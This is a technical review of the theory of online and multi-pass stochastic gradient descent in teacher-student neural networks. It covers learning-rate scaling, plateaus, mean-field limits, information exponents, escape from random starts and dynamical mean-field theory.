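The rule of KN/η examples holds for networks that average the outputs of their hidden units. Saad and Solla's student sums the outputs of its hidden units, and its update has the factor η/N without the 1/K. If student and teacher have K units each, the summed error is K times the averaged one, so a summed network with rate η makes the same weight changes as an averaged network with rate K²η. Interpreting a learning rate therefore requires knowing whether the network sums or averages.

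In the summed convention, time counts examples in units of N, but the largest usable rate depends on K. Saad and Solla examined the equations near the perfect solution and found that the student converges only if

η < √3π/K ≈ 5.4/K

to first order in 1/K. The limit of 2 for the linear student explains this value. After an update, the student's output on the same example shifts by η × (sum of g′(xᵢ)² over all units) times the error. For the erf activation and weight vectors of length one, g′(xᵢ)² averages 2/(π√3) ≈ 0.37, so the total is about 0.37Kη. Setting it equal to 2 gives √3π/K.

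In the averaged convention, the same limit is η < 5.4K. For K = 32 the limit is 174, so the rate of 178 in the table would be slightly too high for a student with a matching 32-unit teacher.

Width also lengthens the plateau. For large K, the time constant given earlier for the growth of differences between hidden units approaches 2πK in rescaled time. One such period takes 2πKN/η examples. At the largest stable rate this becomes

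2πKN × K/(√3π) ≈ 1.15 K²N

which is the number of weights times 1.15K. For N = 1,000 and K = 32 it is about 1.2 million examples, or 37 per weight, for each factor of e by which the differences grow.

Even this estimate is too low for wide networks, because Saad and Solla's time constant neglects the variance term, which is not small at such a high learning rate. *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks* reports the scaling when the rate is optimized throughout training. The best rate on the plateau falls as K^(−5/3), faster than the stability limit near the solution, and the escape time grows as K^(8/3). The two exponents are consistent, because 2πK/η grows as K^(8/3) when η is proportional to K^(−5/3).

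Doubling the number of hidden units, K, in both networks doubles the number of weights but multiplies the number of examples by about 6.3. With natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly it would change the network's outputs, the number of examples grows only as K², so each doubling multiplies it by 4.

These results are consistent with the rule of KN/η, which gives the number of examples in one unit of t, because a task can take many such units. For a student and teacher with K hidden units each, the plateau's time constant of 2πK in the summed convention corresponds to 2πK² units of t. Part of the extra time comes from the task, because the student must distinguish K teacher units. When a wide student learns from a simple teacher, the number of examples can be independent of K.

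### Very many hidden units

The mean-field limit describes a network with so many hidden units that only their distribution matters. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the hidden units to the particles of a gas. With an averaged output, exchanging two units changes nothing, and the expected loss depends only on how densely the units fill the space of possible weight vectors. A unit with weight vector w moves according to

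dw/dt = −∇[V(w) + average of U(w, w′) over all units w′]

Here V(w) is minus the average product of the unit's output and the label, so it is low where the two agree. U(w, w′) is the average product of two units' outputs, so it is high when they duplicate each other. The motion of all the units gives a partial differential equation for their density.

The number of hidden units doesn't appear in this equation. If the density gets close to the best solution in a time independent of N, a wider network reaches about the same error after the same number of examples. Mei and colleagues conclude that this number is proportional to N, even though the network has KN weights.

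The apparent conflict with the rule of KN/η arises because their update leaves out the factor 1/K. Their step is h = η/(KN), apart from a factor of two. If h is chosen independently of K, then η grows in proportion to K, and the width K cancels in KN/η.

The equation has no sampling noise, so it requires a small step h. The variance term has the factor η/K, which equals hN, so it disappears only if h is much smaller than 1/N. The mean-field limit therefore lies in the perfect-learning region of the phase diagram, and one unit of time takes far more than N examples.

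In one of their experiments, the step was 10⁻⁶, far below 1/N = 0.025, so a unit of time took a million examples. The task was to separate two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. The network had 40 inputs and 800 hidden units, and thus 32,000 weights, like the network in the table. By symmetry, only the lengths of the weight vectors matter in this task, and the distribution of these lengths closely matched the numerical solution at several times during training.

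The 2018 theorem required many more hidden units than inputs. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed this requirement by bounding the effects of width and step size separately. For fixed output weights, the difference between the network's expected loss and the mean-field prediction is, with high probability, at most about

e^(CT) × [√(log K / K) + √((N + log K) h)]

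at all times up to T. The width term doesn't contain N, so the number of hidden units that the approximation needs depends on the task and the activation function but not on the number of inputs. For the problem of separating two Gaussian clouds, this lowered the required width from a multiple of N to a constant, while the number of examples stayed proportional to N.

At K = 32 the width term is still large, since 1/√32 is 0.18 even without the logarithm. The equations for the overlaps don't have this error because they track each unit individually, but with 32 student units and four teacher units they involve 128 values of R and 528 of Q.

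*From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* describes a compromise for small η/K, which tracks each unit's overlaps with the teacher and the squared length of the rest of its weight vector. This takes 160 equations in this example. The remaining parts of the weight vectors start in random directions, so when N is large they are nearly at right angles to each other and their mutual overlaps hardly matter. The error of this reduction is of order 1/√K + 1/√N.

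*The merged-staircase property* (2022) extends the mean-field bound to steps that average over b fresh examples. The largest permitted step grows in proportion to b until b is about N, so larger batches up to that size reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples, which stays proportional to N. Beyond that size, the permitted step stops growing, and larger batches use more examples for the same progress.

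### As many hidden units as inputs

Mean-field results with a number of examples proportional to N depend on a target that can be learned in a bounded amount of learning time. Zhou and colleagues studied a harder case, in which student and teacher have the same width K and K grows in proportion to N, so the number of weights grows as N². The student's output is the sum of its units divided by √K. Under this third convention, one unit of t takes N/(2η) examples.

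The overlaps are too many to follow individually here, so Zhou and colleagues follow their distribution. They split the activation function into Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, and found that the student learns the teacher's function in stages:

- **Linear part.** This takes about N/η examples. It depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which has N unknown components.
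- **Quadratic part.** This takes about N²/η examples. It depends on a symmetric N × N matrix with about N²/2 unknown entries, which is of the order of the number of weights.
- **Individual teacher units.** At a fixed learning rate this takes about K^(1+r/2)/η examples, apart from logarithms. The exponent r is the degree of the first Hermite component above the quadratic one, 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU.

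During the linear and quadratic stages, the overlap between each student unit and each teacher unit stays small, of order 1/√N, and the overlaps are nearly Gaussian. A few equations for collective quantities then predict the error accurately. Once student units specialize, some overlaps separate from the rest and this description fails.

The number of examples needed is therefore of the same order as the number of weights only for the quadratic part. If K and N both double, the number of weights rises fourfold, but the number of examples needed for specialization rises about 5.7-fold for tanh and eightfold for ReLU. According to work on the best error that any method could achieve, the corresponding transition occurs at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. The extra examples are thus needed because of online learning, since the data contain enough information much earlier.

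Noise could increase the number of examples further. If the learning rate must be low enough for the signal from one teacher unit to exceed the gradient noise at the start of specialization, the number of examples grows as K^r, up to logarithmic factors. This is K times as many as one student unit needs to learn a one-unit teacher, because each teacher unit supplies only a small part of the label.

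Simulations with K = N up to 560 and a fixed rate of 0.1 nevertheless followed the faster K^(1+r/2) law. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what they call quadratic shielding. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, any random deviation in them raises the error, and training corrects the deviation long before specialization begins. Noise therefore accumulates more slowly. They estimate that a ReLU network can tolerate a learning rate about 75 times higher than it otherwise would, assuming the correction is perfect. Measurements of how far the overlaps drift over time support this explanation but do not prove it.

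### Sharing weights between positions

Comparing a convolutional network with a locally connected one directly tests whether fewer weights mean fewer examples. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. A locally connected network looks at the same patches but has a separate kernel for each position. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares both kinds of student, trained online on labels from a convolutional teacher. The inputs have P positions with D features each, and P stays fixed while D goes to infinity. The locally connected student has P times as many weights as the convolutional one.

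When the positions are statistically independent, the locally connected student follows the same learning curve as the student with a shared kernel but needs exactly P times as many examples. The number of examples per weight is therefore the same. In each step, the shared kernel receives a gradient contribution from every position, while each separate kernel receives one only from its own position.

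The match holds at any learning rate because it includes the variance term. The P contributions lie along independent pieces of the input and are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths also add up to P times the value for one position. Simulations with D = 1,000, P = 4 and η = 1 agreed with the equations, and the two error curves coincided after time was rescaled by a factor of four.

Correlations between positions break this proportionality. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same learning rate, the locally connected student learned faster than the convolutional one even without any rescaling, although it had four times as many weights. Noisy labels also cost the convolutional student more. At a small learning rate η, Mori and Weber find final errors of

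- ησ²P / (π√(1+2T)) for the locally connected student
- the same amount plus ησ²P(P−1)c / (π√((1+T)² − T²c²)) for the convolutional student

where c is the correlation and T is the mean square of the teacher's weights. For P = 4, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the convolutional student's final error is 2.3 times as large. Its errors at different positions come from the same kernel and inherit the correlation of the inputs, so they add up in the output. The errors of separate kernels are independent and partly cancel.

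Each student has its own best learning rate, so comparing them at equal rates is not entirely fair. When Mori and Weber gave each student the constant rate that minimized its error at the end of the run, the locally connected student did better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs. The stronger the correlation between positions, the longer the run had to be before weight sharing helped. The convolutional student's best rate was lower whenever the positions were correlated, which made up for its higher noise floor at equal rates.

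The number of examples a convolutional student needs depends on its kernel size in a way that the number of weights does not predict. If the student's kernel spans as many positions as the teacher's, the number of examples is proportional to D. A larger kernel has only a constant factor more weights, but in numerical solutions of the equations the number of examples grows as D log D. The larger kernel can represent the teacher in several shifted positions, and training first leads to a compromise between them that treats the two ends of the kernel alike. The student leaves this state only because its random starting weights have an asymmetry of order 1/√D.

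## When training starts near a symmetric point

The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs N only if the learning time needed doesn't depend on N. Random starting weights often break this condition. The overlap between two random vectors of length one is a sum of N small terms with random signs, so its size is about 1/√N, or 0.03 for a thousand inputs and 0.001 for a million. In the limit of infinite N, the student therefore starts with zero overlap with the target, which for many targets is a fixed point of the differential equations. For those targets, the student never learns in the limit, although at finite N it does learn after a delay that grows with N.

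### Escape from zero overlap

The simplest example is phase retrieval, where the label is (B·ξ)² plus noise of variance σ². B and −B give the same labels, so a student perpendicular to B is equally far from both correct answers, and the average update moves it toward neither.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, studied a student that also squares its weighted sum and whose weight vector they rescaled to a fixed length after every update. In rescaled time τ = ηα, its overlap R follows

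dR/dτ = R [4(1 − 6η)(1 − R²) − 2ησ²]

At R = 0 the right-hand side is zero. A small overlap grows exponentially at the rate 4 − 2η(12 + σ²), provided η is below 2/(12 + σ²). Growing from 1/√N to a fixed size takes a time proportional to ½ ln N. For a random start, the number of examples that reduces the excess error (the error above the noise level) by a tenth is about

μ = N ln(0.1N + 0.9) / (η [8 − 4η(12 + σ²)])

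The best learning rate is 1/(12 + σ²), half the largest one that works. With exact labels, the number of training examples needed is then 3N ln(0.1N + 0.9), which is 13.8N for a thousand inputs and 34.5N for a million.

Sampling noise does not cause this delay. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) notes that gradient flow also needs time of order log N to escape a random start. Arnaboldi and colleagues compared simulations at N = 3,000 with two versions of the differential equation, one of which includes the noise. The noise explained the scatter between runs but hardly changed the escape time.

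At the best rate, the noise adds as much to the variance of the early overlap as the random start does. This doubles the variance, which brings the escape forward by only 3N ln 2 examples, or about 2N, for any N.

The random start has a larger effect. A student that begins with a tenth of the typical overlap needs about 14N extra examples. Over many runs, the escape time has a standard deviation of about 7N examples, and the factor of 7 does not shrink as the network grows. The overlaps are therefore not self-averaging during the escape, so two large networks with the same learning rate can differ visibly at the same α because one has escaped and the other has not.

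### Why the error bounds fail

The error bounds for large N grow exponentially with time. In *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, the bound at time t, in units of KN/η examples, is

e^(Ct) √(η/KN)

For any fixed t, the bound vanishes as N grows. But if small overlaps grow as e^(ωt), the student escapes the fixed point only when e^(ωt) is about √N. Two solutions that start close together near the fixed point also separate at the rate ω, so C cannot be smaller than ω. At the escape time, the bound is therefore at least √N × √(η/KN) = √(η/K), which does not depend on N. If C is twice ω, the bound grows as √N.

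The scatter in escape times shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. A curve that starts at exactly zero overlap is wrong for every finite network, but one that starts from a particular run's overlap is much more accurate, especially at small learning rates. In phase retrieval with exact labels, the noise adds about 6η to a starting variance of one (in units of 1/N), so at η = 0.001 a single run closely follows the curve that starts from its own overlap, even through the escape.

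### The information exponent

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) classifies tasks by how flat the expected loss is near zero overlap. The tasks have a single unknown direction B, the student's weight vector J has length one, and the expected loss depends only on the overlap R = J·B. The information exponent k is the power of R in the first non-constant term when the loss is expanded around R = 0, so a larger k means the loss is flatter near R = 0.

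For Gaussian inputs and a student with the teacher's activation function g, the expected loss is

φ(R) = Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − Rʲ) + constant

where uⱼ is the average of g(z) times the j-th normalized Hermite polynomial, for a standard Gaussian z. The exponent is therefore the order of the first Hermite polynomial, apart from the constant one, that g contains. The function x³ contains a linear part and has exponent 1. Subtracting 3x removes exactly that part, so x³ − 3x has exponent 3.

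| Exponent k | Activation functions | Examples needed, without constants and extra logarithms | Increase when N doubles from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear, sigmoid, ReLU, x³ | N | 2-fold |
| 2 | x², absolute value | N log N | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | N² | 4-fold |
| 4 | fourth Hermite polynomial | N³ | 8-fold |

The student has N weights in every row, so the number of weights alone cannot determine the number of examples. The exponent also depends on the student's activation function. If it differs from the teacher's, each uⱼ² becomes the product of the two functions' coefficients. A linear student trained on the target x² − 1 has a flat expected loss and never finds the direction, even with unlimited examples. If the leading product is negative, training pushes the overlap back to zero.

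### Where the powers of N come from

Near zero overlap, the gradient of the expected loss is proportional to R^(k−1), so the mean motion is

dR/dτ = c R^(k−1), with c = k uₖ²

Starting from R₀ = 1/√N, this gives three kinds of waiting time:

- For k = 1, R grows at a constant speed, and τ does not depend on N.
- For k = 2, R grows exponentially, and τ is ln N/(2c).
- For k of 3 or more, τ is about N^((k−2)/2) / (c(k−2)).

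One unit of τ takes N/η examples. If η could stay constant, training with k ≥ 3 would take N × N^((k−2)/2) = N^(k/2) examples, or N^1.5 for k = 3. The table gives N² instead because noise requires a smaller learning rate.

Each update adds about η²v/N to the squared length of the weight vector, where v is the average of δ² at zero overlap. Rescaling the vector to length one then shrinks R slightly. Including this effect gives

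dR/dτ = c R^(k−1) − (ηv/2) R

For k = 2 both terms are proportional to R, so the largest usable η does not depend on N. With v = 4(12 + σ²) for phase retrieval, the equation reproduces the limit of 2/(12 + σ²). For larger k the learning term is much weaker than the shrinkage at small R, and it wins at R = 1/√N only if η is below about N^(−(k−2)/2). The number of examples is then

N^(k/2) × N^((k−2)/2) = N^(k−1)

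The random part of the updates puts the same limit on η. Over αN examples it moves R by about η√(α/N), which stays comparable to the starting overlap of 1/√N only if αη² is at most of order one. Substituting α = N^((k−2)/2)/η limits η to at most order N^(−(k−2)/2).

For x³ − 3x with exact labels, c is 18 and v is 3,456. If we ignore the random part of the motion, the equation gives a best rate of about 0.0074/√N and an escape after about 13N² examples, which is 118 million at N = 3,000. In simulations at this size, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the students 90 million examples, and the students used nearly all of them to reach a sizeable overlap. The calculation therefore gives the right order of magnitude as well as the right power of N.

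Their theorems confirm the powers up to logarithmic factors. If the expected loss falls steadily as R rises from 0 to 1, then for k ≥ 3 the student finds the teacher when α grows faster than N^(k−2)(log N)², with η between 1/α and 1/√α. It fails to reach any fixed overlap when α grows more slowly than N^(k−2). For k = 2, it succeeds when α grows faster than (log N)² and fails when α grows more slowly than log N. The theorems assume a positive starting overlap, which half of all random starts have. The sign of the overlap makes no difference for even k, but for odd k ≥ 3 a student with a negative overlap first drifts back toward zero.

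The lower bound for k ≥ 3 assumes that αη² stays bounded. Without this assumption, for any bounded learning rate, Ben Arous and colleagues can rule out success only with fewer than N^(k/2) examples. Larger learning rates are unlikely to help, though, because they strengthen the shrinkage that keeps the overlap near zero.

The rescaling to length one is convenient for the proofs but unusual in practice. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) removes it and proves that standard SGD, with a loss based on the correlation between output and label, also needs roughly N^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 2. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), a smoothed form of online SGD needs only about N^(k/2) examples, the fewest possible for methods that use the data only through correlations between labels and functions of the inputs. Using each example more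 than once can lower the number further.

### Fluctuations at the starting point

The exponents describe how long the student takes to leave, but not how its overlap moves while it is still of order 1/√N. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) derives this motion for step sizes η/N with η fixed, without rescaling the weight vector. For exponents of 2 or more, R stays at zero for all time in the ordinary differential equations, and only the student's length changes. But the magnified overlap Z = √N × R follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process like the one in the matrix example, with a force proportional to Z.

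For k ≥ 3, the force always pulls Z back to zero if the student's length has settled at its fixed point. The variance term lengthens the weight vector without changing the average overlap, and the gradient shortens the vector again, which also reduces the overlap. Rangriz's formula for the strength of the pull works out to ηv/(2r²), where r is the student's length. At r = 1, this equals the shrinkage term in the equation for the rescaled student.

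In the same magnified variable, the learning term is cZ^(k−1) × N^(−(k−2)/2), which vanishes as N grows. It can be comparable to the pull only if η shrinks at the same rate, which gives the same limit on the learning rate a third time. At a fixed η, escape requires a rare fluctuation that carries the overlap from 1/√N to a fixed size, which should take far more than N^(k−1) examples.

For k = 2 the learning term is also proportional to Z, and the sign of the total force depends on the task. In phase retrieval at small η, the student's squared length settles at 1/3, and Z grows at a rate of 4 per unit of τ, the same as for a student of fixed length. If the noise variance σ² is at most 4, the force is repelling at every learning rate that keeps the student's length bounded. With exact labels, the length stays bounded for η up to about 0.18.

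With noisier labels, the force pulls inward over a narrow range of high learning rates. At σ² = 20, this range runs from η = 0.0625 to about 0.073. A student trained in this range stays near zero overlap, even though a somewhat smaller rate would let it learn in about N log N examples. Ben Arous and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the matrix example.

### Wider networks do not wait much less

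Adding hidden units increases the number of weights, but the number of examples needed still scales as N log N. Arnaboldi and colleagues extended their formula to students that average the outputs of K squaring units while the teacher still has one. With exact labels and the best learning rate for each width, a student with four units, and so 4N weights, needs about a quarter as many examples as a student with one unit, and a student with infinitely many needs about a sixth. Training the output weights as well made little difference to the escape in simulations with 20 and 50 units and a thousand inputs.

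*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyses students with K squaring units and teachers with M, which can be more than one. The student first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors, which takes a time of order one. Its error then stays nearly constant while each overlap with the teacher grows exponentially from about 1/√N. The units do not influence one another at this stage, so a wider student gains only by having more random starts, one of which may have a larger initial overlap.

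In their numerical solutions for M = 3, the best learning rate grew in proportion to K. With η = η₀K, the expected relative reduction of the loss at small η₀ is

(4/N) × (e^(16η₀α/M) − 1) / (1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2))

The exponent contains M but not K, so the number of examples is proportional to MN log N. The teacher has MN weights, and the student has KN. According to the formula, at N = 10,000 and M = 3, increasing K from three to infinity shortens the time to halve the loss by about 6.5%. Simulations with N = 10,000, K = 6 and M = 3 agreed with the full differential equations when both started from the same overlaps.

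The tiny starting overlaps also determine which solution the student reaches. Rotating the student's hidden units into one another leaves its output unchanged, so the perfect solutions form a continuous family. Bocchi and colleagues show that at small learning rates the student converges to the solution closest to its starting weights, which can be identified from the initial overlaps alone. Two students whose overlaps differ by only 1/√N at the start can therefore both reach zero error with very different final overlaps.

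### Starts that restore the proportional rule

The delay disappears if the initial overlap does not shrink with N. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that from any fixed positive overlap, the student's path stays close to gradient descent on the expected loss. With a suitably small learning rate, any number of examples that grows faster than N is then enough to find the teacher, whatever the information exponent. In their simulations at N = 3,000, four runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 followed nearly the same curve and converged within 500N examples, for both x² and x³ − 3x. The paths of runs from random starts varied widely.

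They conclude that for k ≥ 2 the search for a first sizeable overlap uses almost all the data, and that the descent afterwards takes only about N examples. The descent is this short only if the learning rate does not shrink with N. If a student with k ≥ 3 keeps the small learning rate of the search phase, the descent takes N/η, or about N^(k/2), examples, which is still a vanishing share of the roughly N^(k−1) used in the search.

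If the overlap starts at N^(−ζ), with ζ between 0 and ½, the same drift and shrinkage terms give about N^(1+2(k−2)ζ) examples for k ≥ 3. For k = 3 and ζ = ¼ this is about N^1.5, compared with N for a fixed overlap and N² for a random start. For k = 2, the log N factor remains for any power-law decay of the starting overlap, and only its coefficient changes. A fixed overlap normally requires prior information about the teacher, because the chance that a random vector has one is exponentially small in N.

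Random starts are good enough when the loss has a slope at zero overlap, which means k = 1. Small changes to the task can create or remove this slope. In a model of two Gaussian clusters centred at B and −B, the exponent k is 1 if the clusters have unequal shares of the data and 2 if the shares are equal. With unequal shares, the mean of the inputs points toward the larger cluster, which reveals the direction of B.

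The same search phase appears in attention layers, the components of language models that combine information from different positions in a text. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) finds that a single attention layer trained online must first develop a small overlap with the target direction or with the vectors that encode position. This phase takes at least as many examples as the rest of training.

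When the teacher has several hidden units, a loss with a slope at zero overlap does not guarantee the proportional rule. Saad and Solla's student leaves zero overlap quickly because the erf function has a linear part, but it then stays on a plateau until the differences between its hidden units become visible. These differences start at about 1/√N and grow with a time constant of 21.7 for three hidden units, so they become visible after a time τ of roughly 21.7 × ½ ln N, which is 75 for a thousand inputs and 150 for a million.

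## When examples are used more than once

Most networks train repeatedly on a fixed set of P examples, so the number of updates μ no longer equals the number of examples, as it does in online learning. The number of updates per input, α = μ/N, is still the learning time. The number of examples per input, ρ = P/N, limits what the student can learn however long it trains. The differential equations for R and Q apply only when there are far more examples than updates.

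### Why repeats break the equations

If each update picks one of the P examples at random, about 5% of the first 0.1P updates repeat an earlier example. Among the first P updates, 37% do, and after several times P updates, nearly every new update is a repeat.

A repeated example differs from a fresh one because the weights already depend on it. Its earlier update shifted the student's weighted sum on that example, x = J·ξ, by about ηδ, and part of this shift remains when the example returns, despite the updates in between. For a fresh example x is Gaussian, but for a repeated one it also contains the leftover shift, which usually depends nonlinearly on the label. The distribution of x over the training set is then no longer Gaussian, and R and Q no longer determine the average update.

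In *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, Coolen and Saad simulated perceptrons with N = 10,000 inputs and 5,000 training examples. After 50N updates, training had used each example about 100 times. If the sums were Gaussian, plotting the student's sum against the teacher's for each training example would give a round cloud. The actual clouds were far from round, and their shape depended on the learning rule. New examples still produce Gaussian sums, so the training error and the generalization error differ.

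### A linear student with a finite training set

For a linear student, the leftover shift is proportional to the error, so an exact solution is possible. Sollich and Barber derived it in *Online learning from finite training sets* for a student that starts with all weights at zero and picks a random example from a fixed set at each update. The labels come from a linear teacher with added noise, and the student may use weight decay. The solution holds as N and P go to infinity together, with ρ and α fixed.

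Even here, R and Q do not form a closed system. Let A be the average of the matrix ξξᵀ over the training set. Without noise or weight decay, R changes at the rate η B·A(B − J). With unlimited data, A is the identity matrix and this rate becomes η(1 − R). With a finite training set, the equation contains a new overlap, B·AJ, whose equation contains B·A²J, and so on. Sollich and Barber replaced the overlaps with functions such as B·exp(hA)J, which depend on an extra variable h. Each derivative with respect to h adds a factor of A, so a few functions replace the infinite list of overlaps and obey a closed set of partial differential equations. The predicted error curves agreed with simulations with only 50 inputs.

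Without weight decay, the student still diverges at a learning rate of η = 2, but below that limit a high rate does much less harm when data are scarce. With a noise variance of 0.1, training at η = 1 instead of a vanishing rate raises the final error by less than 6% with half an example per weight, by at most 13% with one, and by up to about 50% with two. If there are fewer examples than weights and no weight decay, the final error does not depend on η, because the student fits every example exactly and the updates vanish.

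The integral equations for linear regression in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* lead to a simple formula for the same effect. Setting the time derivatives to zero gives the student's final squared distance from the teacher, for ρ > 1 and no weight decay:

E = σ²/(ρ − 1) + σ² × η/(2 − η) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The first term is the error of fitting all the examples by least squares. The second is the noise floor of online learning multiplied by 1 − 1/ρ. The factor appears because the student partly fits the noise in its training labels and so makes smaller updates. At ρ = 2 and η = 1 the two terms are σ² and σ²/2, so the second raises the error by 50%, which matches Sollich and Barber's result.

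| Examples per weight ρ | E/σ² at η = 1 | E/σ² at η = 0.1 | E/σ² at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

With five examples per weight, the equations that assume unlimited data are only 5% off at η = 1, but at η = 0.01 they predict an error 50 times too small. Sollich and Barber likewise found that the infinite-data results are accurate when the learning rate causes most of the final error. People choose learning rates to avoid that situation, which makes these results "essentially useless" in practice.

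A finite set also changes the speed of learning. At small rates and without weight decay, the slowest part of the error decays as e^(−cα), with

c = η(√ρ − 1)²/ρ

The rate c is close to η when ρ is large, but only 0.086η at ρ = 2, so the last stage takes about 12 times as many updates. At ρ = 1, c is zero because some directions in weight space hardly occur in the training inputs. Larger steps speed up learning along these shallow directions. With little or no weight decay, the learning rate that gives the fastest late convergence is close to 2 at ρ = 1 and falls towards 1 as 1 + 2/√ρ when ρ is large.

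Sollich and Barber also compared online learning with batch learning, which adds up the gradients of all P examples before each update. They gave each method its best learning rate and weight decay for the same final learning time, and the difference in generalization error was negligible. Online updates are noisier but allow higher learning rates. For large ρ, batch learning diverges above η = 2/ρ, while online learning diverges only above η = 2. With the best rate, online learning came close to its lowest possible error after about ten updates per weight. The best rate for a run of length α had the form (a + b ln α)/α, where a and b are constants. Choosing the rate well mattered much more than tuning the weight decay.

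### Equations with a memory

A generalized set of overlaps is not enough to describe nonlinear students. In *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) tracked R, Q and the joint distribution, across the training set, of the student's and teacher's sums, which is equivalent to infinitely many order parameters. They closed the equations with dynamical replica theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets. It assumes that, at each moment, all weight vectors with the same order parameters are equally likely, and it averages over the possible training sets. Their diffusion equation for the joint distribution has Gaussian solutions only when ρ goes to infinity, in which case it reduces to the one-pass theory.

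The theory reproduced the exact solutions for batch learning with the Hebb rule, which ignores the student's own output. For two error-correcting rules, it agreed very well with simulations at N = 10,000. However, it describes the state of training by quantities measured at a single moment, and its assumption of equal likelihood discards information about how the student reached that state.

Other methods keep that history. The cavity method starts by leaving one example out. The weights that result from training on the rest are independent of it, so its weighted sum, w, is Gaussian. Putting the example back changes each weight only slightly, but these changes all point along the example's own input and add up to an effect of order one. For a student with one hidden unit, the sum on this example at time α is

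x(α) = w(α) + η Σⱼ G(α, αⱼ) δⱼ

where the αⱼ are the earlier times at which training used the example and δⱼ is the value of δ at each of them. The response function G(α, αⱼ) is the fraction of a push to the weights at time αⱼ that still remains at time α. For a linear student with plentiful data it is e^(−η(α−αⱼ)). A fresh example has no earlier times, so the sum over j is empty and x is Gaussian.

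The formula also shows why a small learning rate does not remove the effect of repeats. With plentiful but finite data, training uses each example about 1/ρ times per unit of α. Each use adds ηδ to the student's sum, and this addition fades at the rate η. The gain and the decay balance when the accumulated shift is about δ/ρ, which does not depend on η.

The equation for a single weight has a similar memory term. G and the covariance of w between different times depend in turn on the distribution of x, so researchers have to guess them, simulate the resulting random process on a computer, recompute them and repeat until they stop changing. Physicists can also derive such equations with generating functionals, which average the probabilities of entire training histories over all possible training sets. Coolen and Saad credit Horner (1992) with the first rigorous analysis of this kind, for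 perceptrons whose weights take only two values. Heimel and Coolen later applied the approach to learning from restricted training sets.

This description is now called dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). Earlier versions for SGD required batches proportional to the size of the training set. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proves it for batches of one example and for any batch size that grows more slowly than P. The theorem covers any fixed number of passes through the data, with N and P growing in proportion. It assumes independent inputs, a fixed number of hidden units, and smooth activation and loss functions.

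In their equations, the times αⱼ form a Poisson process with an average of one use per pass. In any one pass, training skips about 37% of the examples, uses another 37% once and uses the rest at least twice. This randomness does not average out, because each example has its own history of use. If the learning rate goes to zero, the equations reduce to gradient flow on the training error. If ρ goes to infinity while α stays fixed, the memory terms vanish and the equations reduce to those of Saad and Solla.

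*High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow* replaces the random jumps with continuous Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Fan and Wang showed that this gives the same errors as SGD in linear regression but not in general. In their simulations of nonlinear problems, SGD could settle in minima whose generalization error differed from that of the minima reached by gradient flow or the Gaussian version, and DMFT predicted these differences. The Gaussian version is still accurate when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is small. For logistic regression with 1,024 inputs, 2,048 examples and batches of ten, its predictions agreed well with the average training and test errors of ten SGD runs.

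Collins-Woodfin and colleagues regard the complexity of the equations as the main drawback of DMFT. For one hidden unit, the one-pass theory needs two functions of one time variable, whereas DMFT needs several functions of two time variables.

### Learning hard directions from a reused batch

For some targets, reusing examples greatly reduces the number that training needs. Online learning needs about N² examples for the target x³ − 3x, whose information exponent is 3. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a single ReLU unit on this target in simulations with 5,000 inputs and batches of 3N examples (*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*). Two gradient steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the teacher. Training with a new batch at every step gave no clear overlap, although it used more data.

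The second step makes the difference because it sees a transformed label. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one unit that starts at zero weights and takes two steps on the same example. In the scaling with steps of size η/N, and keeping only the part of the gradient that contains the label y, the first step raises the unit's weighted sum on that example to ηg′(0)y. The second step then moves the weights along ξ in proportion to

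y g′(ηg′(0)y) = g′(0)y + ηg′(0)g″(0)y² + ½η²g′(0)²g‴(0)y³ + …

so the student also learns from the square and the cube of the label. For the target y = z³ − 3z, where z is the teacher's weighted sum, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. Cubing gives more weight to the largest labels, and these have the same sign as z. The cubed label therefore has information exponent 1, and a number of examples proportional to N is enough.

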